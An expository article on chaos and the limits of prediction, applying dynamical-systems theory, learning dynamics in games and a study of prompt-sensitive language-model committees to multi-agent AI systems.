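# Sensitivity to Initial Conditions and the Limits of Prediction in Multi-Agent AI Systems

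## Interacting agents and what it means to predict them

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs whose actions or messages change what the other programs observe. Like the weather, such a group may be sensitive to initial conditions, meaning that two runs that start almost alike diverge until they are no more alike than two unrelated runs. This is one of several reasons why the behaviour of interacting agents is hard to predict, and one kind of forecast may still work for a group when another fails. The subject draws on the mathematics of dynamical systems, which studies how things change over time under given laws, and on the much newer engineering of agents built from language models.

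### Agents and the links between them

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out. The agents discussed here are usually built around a language model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions, such as a web search or a payment, and turns the results back into text for the next round. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts memory as a tool, along with web browsers and a computer interface. Verbs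 like "plan" and "choose" describe what the outputs look like and don't imply that the model has a mind.

Two agents form a multi-agent system if one can affect what the other does or knows. The simplest link is a message, which may be ordinary prose or follow a protocol such as A2A (agent-to-agent). *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that in A2A each agent presents a card listing its capabilities so that others can delegate tasks to it. Agents may also share a memory, a file or database that they all read and write. *EpiCon* (2026) says that communication determines how information moves among agents, while memory determines what remains available over time. A note in a shared file can therefore influence an agent that starts work a week after the note's writer has stopped.

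A shared environment is the easiest link between agents to overlook. Agents that edit the same code or draw on the same bank account affect one another even if they never exchange messages. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that few organisations were deliberately connecting their agents, apart from coding tools that start several worker agents at once. But office assistants acting for different people could already interact through shared documents and calendars, so a multi-agent system can form without anyone designing it.

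Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a designed multi-agent system. A lead agent receives a question, saves its plan to memory and creates subagents, each with its own search task. The subagents return their findings, and the lead agent decides whether to send out more. The lead agent works partly from the subagents' reports, and other subagents work from its next instructions, so a misleading early report can redirect the whole search.

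That return path creates feedback. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output serves as part of its input. The cycle can amplify or dampen the system's behaviour. If one agent hands a customer's query to a specialist and drops out, it influences the specialist without forming a loop.

Suppose a company gives ten purchasing agents one shared monthly budget of $100,000. Each agent orders supplies for one department and can read the remaining balance before it orders. If the company instructs the agents to postpone whatever can wait when money is short, one large early order makes the others hold back, and the disturbance shrinks. If it instead instructs each agent to make sure that its own department does not go without, the same early order leads the others to buy sooner, which lowers the balance further and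 sets off more early buying. The agents are connected in the same way in both cases, so a diagram of the connections would not show whether the disturbance will shrink or grow.

### States, trajectories and basins

The vocabulary for describing such behaviour comes from physics, and a ball rolling over hilly ground is enough to introduce it. Sommerer, in *The End of Classical Determinism* (1995), uses a landscape with two hollows separated by a ridge. The height of the ground at position x is (1 − x²)², so the hollows are at x = −1 and x = 1 and the ridge is at x = 0. Friction slows the ball, and nothing pushes it after the start.

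The *state* of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. The ball's state is its position and velocity, since a ball at the top of the ridge may be rolling left or right. The *trajectory* is the sequence of states that one run passes through. Friction drains the ball's energy, so practically every trajectory ends with the ball at rest at the bottom of one of the two hollows. Each of these resting states is an *attractor*, a state (or, in some other systems, a set of states) towards which trajectories settle. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its *basin*.

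A basin can be more complicated than a single patch around its attractor. If the ball is released from rest low on the slope to the right of the right-hand hollow, it settles in that hollow. From higher up, it has enough energy to cross the ridge once and ends on the left. From higher still, it crosses twice and ends on the right again, so the two basins alternate in bands up the slope. A small error in placing the ball changes where it stops only if the ball starts near the edge of a band. Even so, placing the ball ten times more accurately makes wrong predictions of the final hollow about ten times rarer. The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate, and it is negative here because neighbouring trajectories mostly draw together.

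For a group of language-model agents, the state consists largely of text. It includes each agent's instructions and conversation so far, the contents of memory, undelivered messages, and the condition of whatever the agents are working on. Hammond and colleagues distinguish agents that learn while they operate from those that don't. If agents don't learn, the weights inside their models stay fixed and have roughly the same role as the shape of the ground in the ball example. If they do learn, their strategies change, so those strategies are part of the state.

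The purchasing agents could have attractors too. For example, if they keep notes from month to month, and each agent orders earlier after its notes record an early shortage, the group might settle into a habit of either steady ordering or rushing in the first week. The events of the first month or two could put the group in the basin of one or the other. The comparison with the ball is limited, though, because two numbers describe the ball's state completely, while there is no agreed way to measure how far apart two long conversations are.

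A deeper difference is that each state of the ball has exactly one future, whereas the environment of a language-model agent is commonly modeled as stochastic. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, sets out this model, in which the current state and the agent's action determine only the probabilities of the next state. Two runs from the same state can therefore diverge at the first step.

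Some of this randomness is deliberate, and a setting called the *sampling temperature* usually controls it. At each step the language model computes a score for every token that could come next, and the program then draws one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score ÷ T), where T is the temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1, the program draws the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token. This removes the deliberate randomness, but web pages, response times and the order in which messages arrive can still vary from run to run.

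Researchers predict what a group of agents will do in two main ways. An *agent-based simulation* represents every agent separately, applies each one's rules of behaviour step by step, and records what happens to the group. The rules may be two lines of code or a call to a full language model. *Mean-field theory* replaces each agent's particular partners with the average state of the population. This reduces a problem with thousands of interacting agents to one typical agent in average surroundings. It works well while random deviations from the average stay small, but it can go wrong in small groups or near a point where the group's behaviour changes.

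### Four things a forecaster may want

Whether a system is predictable depends on what someone wants to predict about it. Sommerer separates predicting a system's exact state from predicting its gross outcome, such as which hollow the ball ends in. For groups of agents, distinguishing four targets is useful, and the purchasing agents can illustrate all four.

The most demanding prediction is the course of one run. To predict whether the laptop order that the seventh agent places on the 14th will go through, a forecaster needs the balance at that moment, which depends on every earlier order by all ten agents. The forecaster therefore also needs the wording of every message and price list that shaped those orders, and the result of every random draw along the way.

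A finance director may only need to know the share of months in which the money runs out before the 20th. Such a forecast doesn't have to be right about any particular month. If the money runs out early in 130 of 1,000 simulated months, each started slightly differently, the estimate is 13%, give or take about two percentage points. That margin covers only sampling error and assumes that the simulated agents behave like the real ones. *Potentials and limits to basin stability estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2017) discusses a forecast of this type for physical systems, the probability that a system stays in its basin under a given spread of disturbances.

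Prediction can also mean finding the conditions under which the outcome changes in kind. Suppose that each purchasing agent brings forward ten cents' worth of its own orders for every dollar that the others brought forward the day before. With ten agents, one early order of $1,000 leads the other nine to move $900 the next day. The group then moves $810, then $729, and the total approaches $10,000 as the daily amounts shrink. With eleven agents, the daily amount stays at $1,000. With twenty, it nearly doubles each day, and the early orders alone would exhaust the $100,000 on the eighth day. A company that knows this can prevent such growth by keeping the group below eleven agents, even if it knows nothing about the laptop order.

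This is a small mean-field calculation, and like others of its kind it ignores variation around the average. Agents order in whole units, since they cannot buy a tenth of a laptop, so in some months a group of ten will start a rush that the average rules out. Rushes become normal at the threshold of eleven agents, but they can still happen in smaller groups, and the only way to learn how often is to count them.

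Finally, someone responsible for the budget may want a bound that the system never exceeds. Such a bound is an *invariant*, a condition that holds at every moment of every possible trajectory. For example, when released from rest, the ball never climbs above its starting height, because friction only removes energy. This is certain even when its final hollow can't be predicted. The purchasing agents' spending stays within $100,000 whatever they do if the payment system refuses every order that exceeds the balance. The system must check the balance and deduct the price in a single step, because spending can exceed the budget if two orders pass the check before either is deducted. The bound also covers only total spending, so it still holds in a month when one department takes the whole budget and the other nine get nothing.

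### Four sources of unpredictability

In 1820 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon de Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse the data. For such an intellect, "nothing would be uncertain" (quoted in Sommerer). This conclusion depends on four assumptions, and the failure of each is a separate source of unpredictability.

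- Small differences can grow, so that an error in the starting state too slight for anyone to notice ends up deciding the result.
- Chance can intervene, so that even an exactly known state has more than one possible future.
- The forecaster's model can leave out causes that act on the real system.
- The calculation can cost too much, so that the answer, though fixed in principle, arrives too late or not at all.

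The growth of small differences and chance call for different remedies. A more exact record of the starting state helps with the first, as does forecasting over a shorter period, but neither helps with chance. Anthropic reports that its agents behave differently from run to run even with identical prompts, so it makes sense to run such a system many times and state how often each outcome occurs. The two problems are easy to confuse in practice. If someone rewords a prompt and gets a different result, the rewording may have had nothing to do with it. Repeating both versions unchanged, often enough to see how much each varies by itself, would help settle the question.

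Running a simulation more times does not help when the model lacks a cause. If employees also place orders by hand from the shared budget and the simulation leaves those orders out, a thousand simulated months may give similar results and all be wrong. The forecaster has to watch the working system, find what is missing and add it to the model. Hammond and colleagues point out that methods designed for a single agent often leave out the other agents, or at best treat them as an outside influence that does not respond.

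If each purchasing agent calls its language model twenty times a day, simulating a thirty-day month takes 6,000 calls, and a decent estimate of frequencies needs a thousand simulated months, or six million calls. Faster or cheaper computing makes this more practical, as does a mean-field approximation, though it loses some accuracy. Some outcomes, including emergent ones (properties of the group that no member has), may be predictable only by running the whole system. A forecaster who can't do that may have to settle for a bound, which can sometimes be proved without simulation.

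## Sensitive dependence on initial conditions

The growth of small differences has the clearest theory of the four sources of unpredictability, and much of that theory began with research on weather. Around 1961, the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to re-examine part of a weather simulation. By his later account, he typed in a line of numbers from a printout, which showed three decimal places where the computer had used six, and restarted the program from there. The equations and the machine were the same, so the new run differed only in the rounding of its starting values. It followed the old run for a while, then diverged until the two were no more alike than unrelated runs.

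A much smaller model helped explain why. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied a layer of fluid heated from below, in which warm fluid rises, cools and sinks again. Three numbers describe its state. X is the strength of the circulation (its sign gives the direction), Y is the temperature difference between the rising and the sinking fluid, and Z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady decline with height. They change according to

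dX/dt = −10X + 10Y

dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

These equations are deterministic. Lorenz started the fluid almost at rest and computed 6,000 steps, each taking his computer about a second. The circulation swung around a steady flow, a little further each time, until about step 1,650. After that it kept reversing direction, after one swing or several, with no repeating pattern.

Lorenz also gave a general reason why nobody can forecast such motion far ahead. A system that stays within bounds must sooner or later come very close to a state it has passed through before. If close states stayed close, the system would then more or less repeat its earlier course. So in a bounded system that never settles into repetition, close states must separate, apart from some odd cases that Lorenz thought unlikely in real fluids. For the atmosphere, this rules out precise forecasts of the distant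 future, but Lorenz wrote that the limit could be "a few days or a few centuries". Twelve years later, Lorenz (1975) was still pointing out that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but doesn't determine how fast.

### The Lyapunov exponent and the prediction horizon

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures that speed. If two trajectories start a tiny distance d₀ apart, their distance after a time t is about

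d(t) = d₀ exp(λt)

The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate, measured over a long time and from a starting distance small enough for the growth to continue. If d₀ is the starting distance and d(t) is the distance at time t, the exponent is the limit of (1/t) ln(d(t)/d₀) as d₀ goes to zero and then t goes to infinity. A system with several variables has one exponent for each, because some directions stretch while others shrink. The largest exponent normally determines how long a forecast lasts.

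Suppose that the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ. The forecast fails at the time T when d(T) = Δ, and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/d₀)

Because of the logarithm, halving the initial error always adds the same amount of time, however small the error already is.

The standard worked example is the logistic map, which turns a number x between 0 and 1 into the next one by the rule x′ = 4x(1 − x). Its exponent is easy to find after a change of variable. Write x = sin²(πm/2), and the rule becomes m′ = 2m when m is below ½ and m′ = 2 − 2m when it is above. (Lorenz used this second rule as an idealised picture of how each peak of Z in his fluid determines the next peak.) It doubles every small difference at every step, so λ = ln 2, or about 0.693 per step. In terms of x the doubling is only an average, as two starts a thousandth apart show:

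| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8416 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9956 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0692 | 0.0187 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 7 | 0.8716 | 0.7650 | 0.1066 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |

The gap even shrinks at the third step, because the curve 4x(1 − x) is nearly flat around x = 0.5. Still, the formula gives 6.6 steps for the gap to reach 0.1, and the actual gap passes 0.1 at step 7.

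With a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ and the same tolerance, T = ln(10⁹)/ln 2, or about 30 steps. Reducing the starting error a thousandfold, to 10⁻¹³, raises T to about 40 steps, and another thousandfold reduction adds ten more. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy therefore adds between three and four steps, whereas for the ball on the hilly ground it made wrong predictions ten times rarer.

The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the rule exactly. If the forecaster's version of the rule is off by 10⁻⁶ at every step, those errors double as well, and after n steps they can add up to about 2ⁿ × 10⁻⁶. A starting error of 10⁻⁶ would grow to about the same size, so the forecast may last only 17 steps even if the forecaster knows the starting state exactly.

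### A horizon that better measurement cannot extend

By this formula, a forecaster can reach any horizon with precise enough measurements, though a longer horizon requires far greater precision. In 1969 Lorenz argued that some flows can't be predicted beyond a fixed horizon, however precise the measurements. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to storm systems, and the small ones change faster. An error in small eddies (swirls of air) soon spoils the forecast for eddies twice their size, then for eddies twice as large again. Measuring smaller eddies confines the initial error to smaller scales, but errors spread faster at those scales, so each refinement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

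*Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a set of slides from the European weather centre ECMWF, calculates how long an error takes to spread from the smallest eddies to the largest. Let k be the inverse of an eddy's size and E(k) the energy of the motion at that size. An error then takes a time of about k^(−3/2) E^(−1/2) to spread to eddies twice as large. In turbulence whose energy falls off as k^(−5/3), this time is proportional to k^(−2/3), so each halving of the size multiplies it by 0.63. If the last doubling takes one day, the total is 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 2.7 days. The last ten doublings account for nearly all of it, and the infinitely many before them add less than forty minutes. The sum is finite whenever the energy falls off more slowly than k^(−3). At exactly k^(−3), every doubling takes equally long, so each halving of the smallest size measured adds the same amount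 of time to the forecast.

Lorenz estimated that cumulus clouds could be predicted about an hour ahead, the highs and lows on a weather map a few days ahead, and the largest motions a few weeks ahead. The main objection to his model, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that it combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with the k^(−5/3) energy spectrum. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues that, in two dimensions, interactions among many small motions can make the large ones more predictable. The smallest eddies also may not be what limits forecasts in practice. In simulations of two winter storms, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the initial errors were greatest at the largest scales, so better large-scale measurements might improve forecasts.

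For groups of agents, the 1969 argument is at most an analogy. It requires a hierarchy of scales in which each smaller scale changes faster than the one above it, and agents that exchange messages need not have one.

### Chaos, randomness and complexity

This behaviour is now called chaos, although Lorenz did not use that name in 1963, according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*. The word usually refers to sensitive dependence in a system that follows fixed rules, stays within bounds and never settles into repetition. The bounds matter because exponential separation alone does not make a system hard to forecast. Two savings accounts that start at $1,000 and $1,001 and earn the same interest move apart exponentially, but the second always stays exactly 0.1% ahead. The logistic map stretches small differences and also folds its range back on itself,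 which brings distant values close together and soon erases the information about where they came from.

Chaos doesn't require randomness; the logistic map, for example, has none. Someone who controls a system can distinguish the effects of chaos from those of randomness by running it twice with the same random draws but slightly different starting points, then checking whether the gap between the runs grows. Many systems have both chaos and randomness. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) points out that chaos remains well defined in the presence of noise. In a noisy chaotic system, randomness keeps introducing small differences, which the dynamics then amplify.

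Chaos does not require complexity. The logistic map is a single short equation and can be chaotic, while a payroll program for a million employees is complicated but not chaotic. The number of agents in a system, or of messages between them, therefore doesn't show whether the system is chaotic.

Long-run frequencies often remain predictable in chaotic systems. The rule for m stretches each half of the range over the whole range, so values that are evenly spread stay evenly spread, and almost every starting value leads to a sequence that visits all parts of the range equally in the long run. In terms of x, this means the logistic map is below 0.1 in about 20% of steps. A forecaster can state that figure for a period a million steps away without knowing which steps will be below 0.1. Lorenz similarly remarked that the details of turbulence are irregular but its statistics often behave regularly.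 Weather services use this difference between details and statistics when they run many slightly different forecasts and report probabilities.

Long-run frequencies sometimes depend on the starting point. A logistic map that starts at exactly 0.75 stays there forever, although the slightest error moves it away. A more serious case is that a system may have several attractors, each with its own frequencies, so the starting point determines which frequencies apply.

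### Learning agents that never settle

Programs that learn from one another can produce chaos too. Suppose two of them play the same game repeatedly. Each has a *strategy*, a set of probabilities for its possible moves, and shifts it towards moves that score well. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Economists have long used this equilibrium to predict which strategies players will settle on. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to play each move a third of the time.

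A common learning rule keeps a running score Q for each move. For the first player, it is

Qᵢ(t+1) = (1 − α) Qᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

xᵢ(t) = exp(β Qᵢ(t)) / Σₖ exp(β Qₖ(t))

Here Aᵢⱼ is the payoff of move i against the opponent's move j, and yⱼ is the probability that the opponent plays j, so the sum is the average payoff of move i against the opponent's current strategy. The second line turns the scores into the probabilities xᵢ, using the formula for sampling tokens at temperature T with β in place of 1/T. The memory loss α sets how much past rounds count. At α = 0 the player weighs all of them equally, and at α = 1 it uses only the latest. The intensity of choice β sets how strongly the player favors moves with higher scores. When β is large, even a small lead in score gives a move most of the probability. The second player updates its strategy by the same rule, using its own payoffs. The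 rule is deterministic because the scores use average payoffs and not the results of single rounds.

With no memory loss and very small adjustments, the rule becomes the *replicator equation*,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

in which a move's probability grows in proportion to how far its payoff, (Ay)ᵢ, exceeds the player's average payoff, x·Ay. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, applied this equation to rock-paper-scissors. A win paid 1 and a loss −1, but each tie moved a small amount ε from the second player to the first. The game was therefore still *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain was always the other's loss. The second player started at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. The first started at 50% rock, with between 1% and 25% paper and the rest scissors.

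With ε = 0, which is ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the strategies moved in regular loops and no starting point produced chaos. With ε = 0.25, starts of 1%, 2% and 3% paper gave Lyapunov exponents of 0.049, 0.035 and 0.017, while starts of 4% and 5% gave exponents too close to zero to indicate chaos. Reducing the starting share of paper from 4% to 3%, and giving that percentage point to scissors, turned a regular run into a chaotic one. With ε = 0.5, the 4% start was also chaotic, and at the fastest rate small differences doubled about every 11 units of model time.

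Regular trajectories lie arbitrarily close to chaotic ones in this game, so a forecaster who knows the initial conditions only approximately may not know whether to expect a regular or a chaotic run. No attractor draws the trajectories together. The average payoff is easier to forecast because in every run it approaches the equilibrium payoff over time, though payoffs at individual steps can be far from that value.

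Other long-run features can be predictable too. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) fitted a model to the chaotic game with ε = 0.25. The points where the model's trajectories crossed a chosen surface formed almost the same pattern as those from the real equations. Chaos can also occur without the tie payment. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte, 2020) found it in ordinary rock-paper-scissors when three learners form a ring, although two linked learners never show it.

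These findings concern one game, but Cheung and Piliouras (2019) proved a result about zero-sum games in general in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*. Their learners use multiplicative weights, which is the rule above with α = 0 and a fixed β. Cheung and Piliouras follow a small cloud of starting scores instead of two nearby starts. Each round multiplies the cloud's volume by 1 + Cβ², plus much smaller terms, where C depends on the current strategies. They show that C is positive whenever every move still has some probability, except in trivial games where each player has a move that is best whatever the opponent does. A small difference then doubles in at most on the order of 1/β² rounds.

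In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Near the equilibrium of half heads and half tails, C = 1. With β = 0.1, the cloud grows by 1% per round, or half a percent in each of the two directions that matter, so distances within it double about every 140 rounds. Halving β makes the doubling take four times as long.

The proof concerns scores, however, and large differences in scores may not produce large differences in play. If heads is so far ahead that a player chooses it practically every time, increasing its lead has no visible effect. The exponential growth also can't go on forever, because a score can change by only a limited amount per round. Cheung and Piliouras guarantee a growth rate only while every move keeps some minimum probability. They also show that play from starting points throughout that range eventually leaves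 it, as at least one move becomes very rare.

A much older result shows that each player's strategy still approaches an equilibrium when averaged over many rounds. Cheung and Piliouras give the example of two competing political parties whose average position is moderate while their actual positions swing between extremes. A correct forecast of the average would be of little use to someone affected by the swings.

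### More moves and more players

A trading program may have thousands of possible moves, far more than the three in rock-paper-scissors. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) gave two players 50 moves each, drew the payoffs at random and kept them fixed while the players learned. They varied the memory loss α and the correlation Γ between the players' payoffs. The game is zero-sum at Γ = −1, and the players' payoffs are independent at Γ = 0. They computed Lyapunov exponents for at least ten random games at each setting, with β = 0.01.

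The players settled when their payoffs were strongly opposed and their memories short. With payoffs closer to unrelated and longer memories, they went round in cycles or became chaotic. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the study to more players and to positively correlated payoffs. Roughly, the combined picture is this:

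| Payoffs | Long memory (small α/β) | Short memory (large α/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed (Γ below 0) | Chaos, or cycles near the boundary | One resting point |
| Unrelated (Γ near 0) | Cycles or chaos | One resting point |
| Aligned (Γ above 0) | One of several resting points, depending on the start | One resting point |

Memory loss has this effect because it pulls every score towards zero, and therefore every strategy towards an even mix. A strong enough pull overcomes the players' reactions to each other. When payoffs are aligned and memories are long, a small difference at the start can still determine which resting point the players reach, much as it determined which hollow the ball settled in, but there is no continuing chaos.

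In the chaotic region, a move could dominate for a while and then fall to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Payoffs alternated between calm stretches and bursts of change, as prices do in financial markets. The chaos could also involve so many independent directions that, in Galla and Farmer's view, no realistic amount of past data would let an opponent forecast it. The number of directions was highest when Γ was about −0.6 and there was hardly any memory loss, and they wrote that they did not understand why. Whether learning settled or became chaotic was still fairly consistent from one random game to the next, except near the boundary between regions. Someone who knows Γ and α/β can therefore often predict whether learning will settle, even when its course is unpredictable.

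Adding players makes it harder for learning to settle. Sanders and colleagues derived the exact threshold for games with unrelated payoffs and very many moves. Learning settles only if α/β is larger than √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players, e is about 2.718 and β is rescaled for the size of the game. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 4.9 for ten. In zero-sum games, two players settle with any memory loss, but three or more need a minimum amount. For opposed payoffs, the region where learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows without limit.

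The simulations behind this are small because the payoff tables grow quickly as players and moves are added. Ten players with ten moves each would need a hundred billion random numbers. Sanders and colleagues simulated two to five players, with 50 moves each for two players but only four each for five. The results matched the theory well for two players and less closely for five. They classed a run as chaotic if it had neither settled nor begun to cycle within 500,000 steps. They report that Lyapunov exponents mostly confirmed chaos, but they had numerical problems computing them and did not present them. The simulations are therefore better evidence that large groups fail to settle than that they are chaotic.

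### Random games and simple learners

In real deployments, payoffs aren't randomly generated, and few agents learn by a two-line formula. Either difference could make the results above irrelevant.

Some failures to settle don't depend much on the formula. Suppose each player picks the best reply to the opponent's last move. They stop only at a pair of moves that are best replies to each other. In a zero-sum game, that pair's payoff to the first player must be the highest in its column of the payoff table and the lowest in its row. If both players have n moves and the payoffs are random, the chance that such a pair exists is (n!)²/(2n − 1)!. This is 2/3 for two moves, 3/10 for three and about 1 in 9,000 for ten. If no such pair exists, the players cycle forever.

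In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017), Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer counted these cycles across two-player games in general. The cycles dominated as the number of moves grew and the payoffs became more opposed. They also predicted failure to settle for six learning algorithms, each with some support from experiments on people. This is good evidence that no single learning rule is to blame, although it concerns failure to settle and not sensitive dependence. The finding on opposed payoffs also seems to conflict with Galla and Farmer's result that strongly opposed payoffs help forgetful players settle. Speed may partly explain the difference, because a best-reply player jumps to a new move at once, while a slow and forgetful learner can drift towards a mixture of moves.

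The games are a more serious problem, because real games have structure. For example, programs that choose between two servers all gain from spreading out. In such *congestion games*, slow learners settle but fast ones overshoot. Let x be the share of programs on the first server and b the balanced share, and suppose that each round lowers ln(x/(1 − x)) by a(x − b), where a is the strength of the reaction. Near balance, each round then multiplies a deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b). With b = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.16 at a = 4, so the group settles quickly. At a = 12 it is −1.52, so each round overshoots the balanced share and leaves a larger deviation on the other side.

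Stronger reactions in congestion games lead to longer cycles and then to chaos. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) reports that memory loss postpones this to a much higher intensity of choice. Populations with mixed learning rates can also become chaotic. In an example from *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, half the population learns three times as fast as the other half, and the system settles when both rates are low but becomes unstable or chaotic as they rise together. Even with memory loss or mixed learning rates, a designer still has to keep reactions slow enough for the system to settle.

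Minor details of how players move or learn can matter as much as the payoffs, and a little randomness in them can make the final outcome easier to predict. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) compares best-reply players who take turns in a fixed order with those who move in random order. In large games, the fixed order almost never leads to an equilibrium in which each player sticks to one move, while the random order almost always does if one exists. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023) finds that mistakes in learning can suppress chaos and bring players to the equilibrium, although in other cases the dynamics stay chaotic.

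Sato and colleagues conjectured that, in some games, sufficiently sophisticated learners end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, where neither can forecast the other. If one player's learning follows a regular pattern, an opponent who can extrapolate will exploit it, so regular cycles should not last among capable players. Nobody has proved this conjecture. Players may not always have an incentive to learn steadily, either, since *Evolution of noisy learning in games* documents cases in which a player gains by learning more erratically.

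Experiments with people give stronger evidence that play fails to settle than that it is chaotic. In *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, groups of twelve played 100 rounds under different payoffs. When winning paid little more than a tie, the groups strayed further from an even mix, as models of gradual adjustment predict and the Nash equilibrium does not. Frey and Goldstone (2013), in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, tested a related game that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. Players reasoned about one another, but the groups moved in stable cycles rather than to an equilibrium, and a forecaster could have used those cycles. Galla and Farmer note that fitting their rule to people's choices gives an average α/β of about 0.03, which could put real players in the chaotic region, but those experiments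 used games with few moves and the fitted values varied widely.

The results apply most directly to programs that adjust numerical strategies while they interact, such as some bidding and pricing systems. A language-model agent with fixed weights adapts through the text in its conversation and memory. This process has no known α or β, and sampling adds randomness that these rules leave out. For groups of such agents, including committees that deliberate over several rounds, researchers have to measure directly whether small differences grow.

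## Small changes in groups of language models

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) made such measurements on committees of five agents. Each committee spent 20 rounds discussing a policy question with three options and then reached a decision. The 12 questions covered immigration, health, income, climate, speech and the governance of AI, with two on each topic. In every round, each agent received the question, a table of the committee's current positions and a window of 15 earlier arguments. It replied with its own argument and a line of numbers showing how strongly it favored each option.

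### Twenty wordings of one question

A committee might answer two wordings differently by chance, so Shimao and colleagues first built a set-up without randomness. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model that anyone can download, on a single graphics processor. The program always took the highest-scoring token, and the researchers fixed every other setting that might vary. When they ran the same committee twice, the records were identical.

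They then prepared 20 versions of each question: the original, ten rephrasings written by an AI model, and nine versions that changed only the formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same numbers, options and constraints. Nothing else differed between runs, so any difference in the discussion had to come from the wording or formatting.

The committees drifted apart over the rounds and often reached different decisions. Shimao and colleagues measured the drift by the average distance between pairs of runs:

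D(t) = 2/(R(R − 1)) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ ‖p̄ᵢ(t) − p̄ⱼ(t)‖

Here R is the number of runs, and p̄ᵢ(t) is the average of the five agents' preferences in round t of run i, written as three shares that add up to 1. If one committee divides its support 50/30/20 among the options and another divides it 40/40/20, the distance between them is 0.14. The largest possible distance is 1.41, which occurs when two committees each give all their support to a different option.

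They then fitted a straight line to ln D(t) over rounds 3 to 20. Its slope, λ̂, is a rough counterpart of the Lyapunov exponent. A slope of 0.05 means the distance grows by about 5% per round.

The slopes were positive for nearly all 12 questions, whether or not the agents had roles such as chair. To see how much this mattered for decisions, Shimao and colleagues also computed the share of the 20 versions that did not lead to the most common decision. A share of 0.60 would mean that only 8 versions led to the most common decision, and with three options the share can't be higher than 0.65. The share was especially high for one question each on health, income, climate and speech.

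Even when the agents judged each question once, without seeing one another's arguments, their decisions varied with the wording. Full discussion tended to increase this variation, most clearly for the health, income and climate questions, although a few settings didn't follow this pattern.

### Identical prompts on commercial servers

Most organisations don't run a model on their own isolated processor. They send prompts to a provider's servers, where many customers share the machines. Shimao and colleagues therefore also ran committees on commercial models, with the temperature at zero and the prompts exactly the same each time. For one of the health questions, about 20 repetitions of each type of committee gave these slopes:

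| Committee | Slope λ̂ per round | Growth of D(t) from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

The last column is exp(17λ̂), the growth implied by each slope over 17 rounds. It measures how fast the runs separated, not how far apart they were. A fivefold increase from 0.01 to 0.05 would probably not change any decision, but one from 0.1 to 0.5 could.

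Adding roles or mixing models raised the slope, but doing both raised it less than mixing alone, so more variety does not always mean more instability. The uniform committees consisted of five copies of GPT-4.1-mini, and the mixed ones combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some of those models may vary more from run to run than GPT-4.1-mini does, even when they work alone, so variety may not be the only reason mixing raised the slope.

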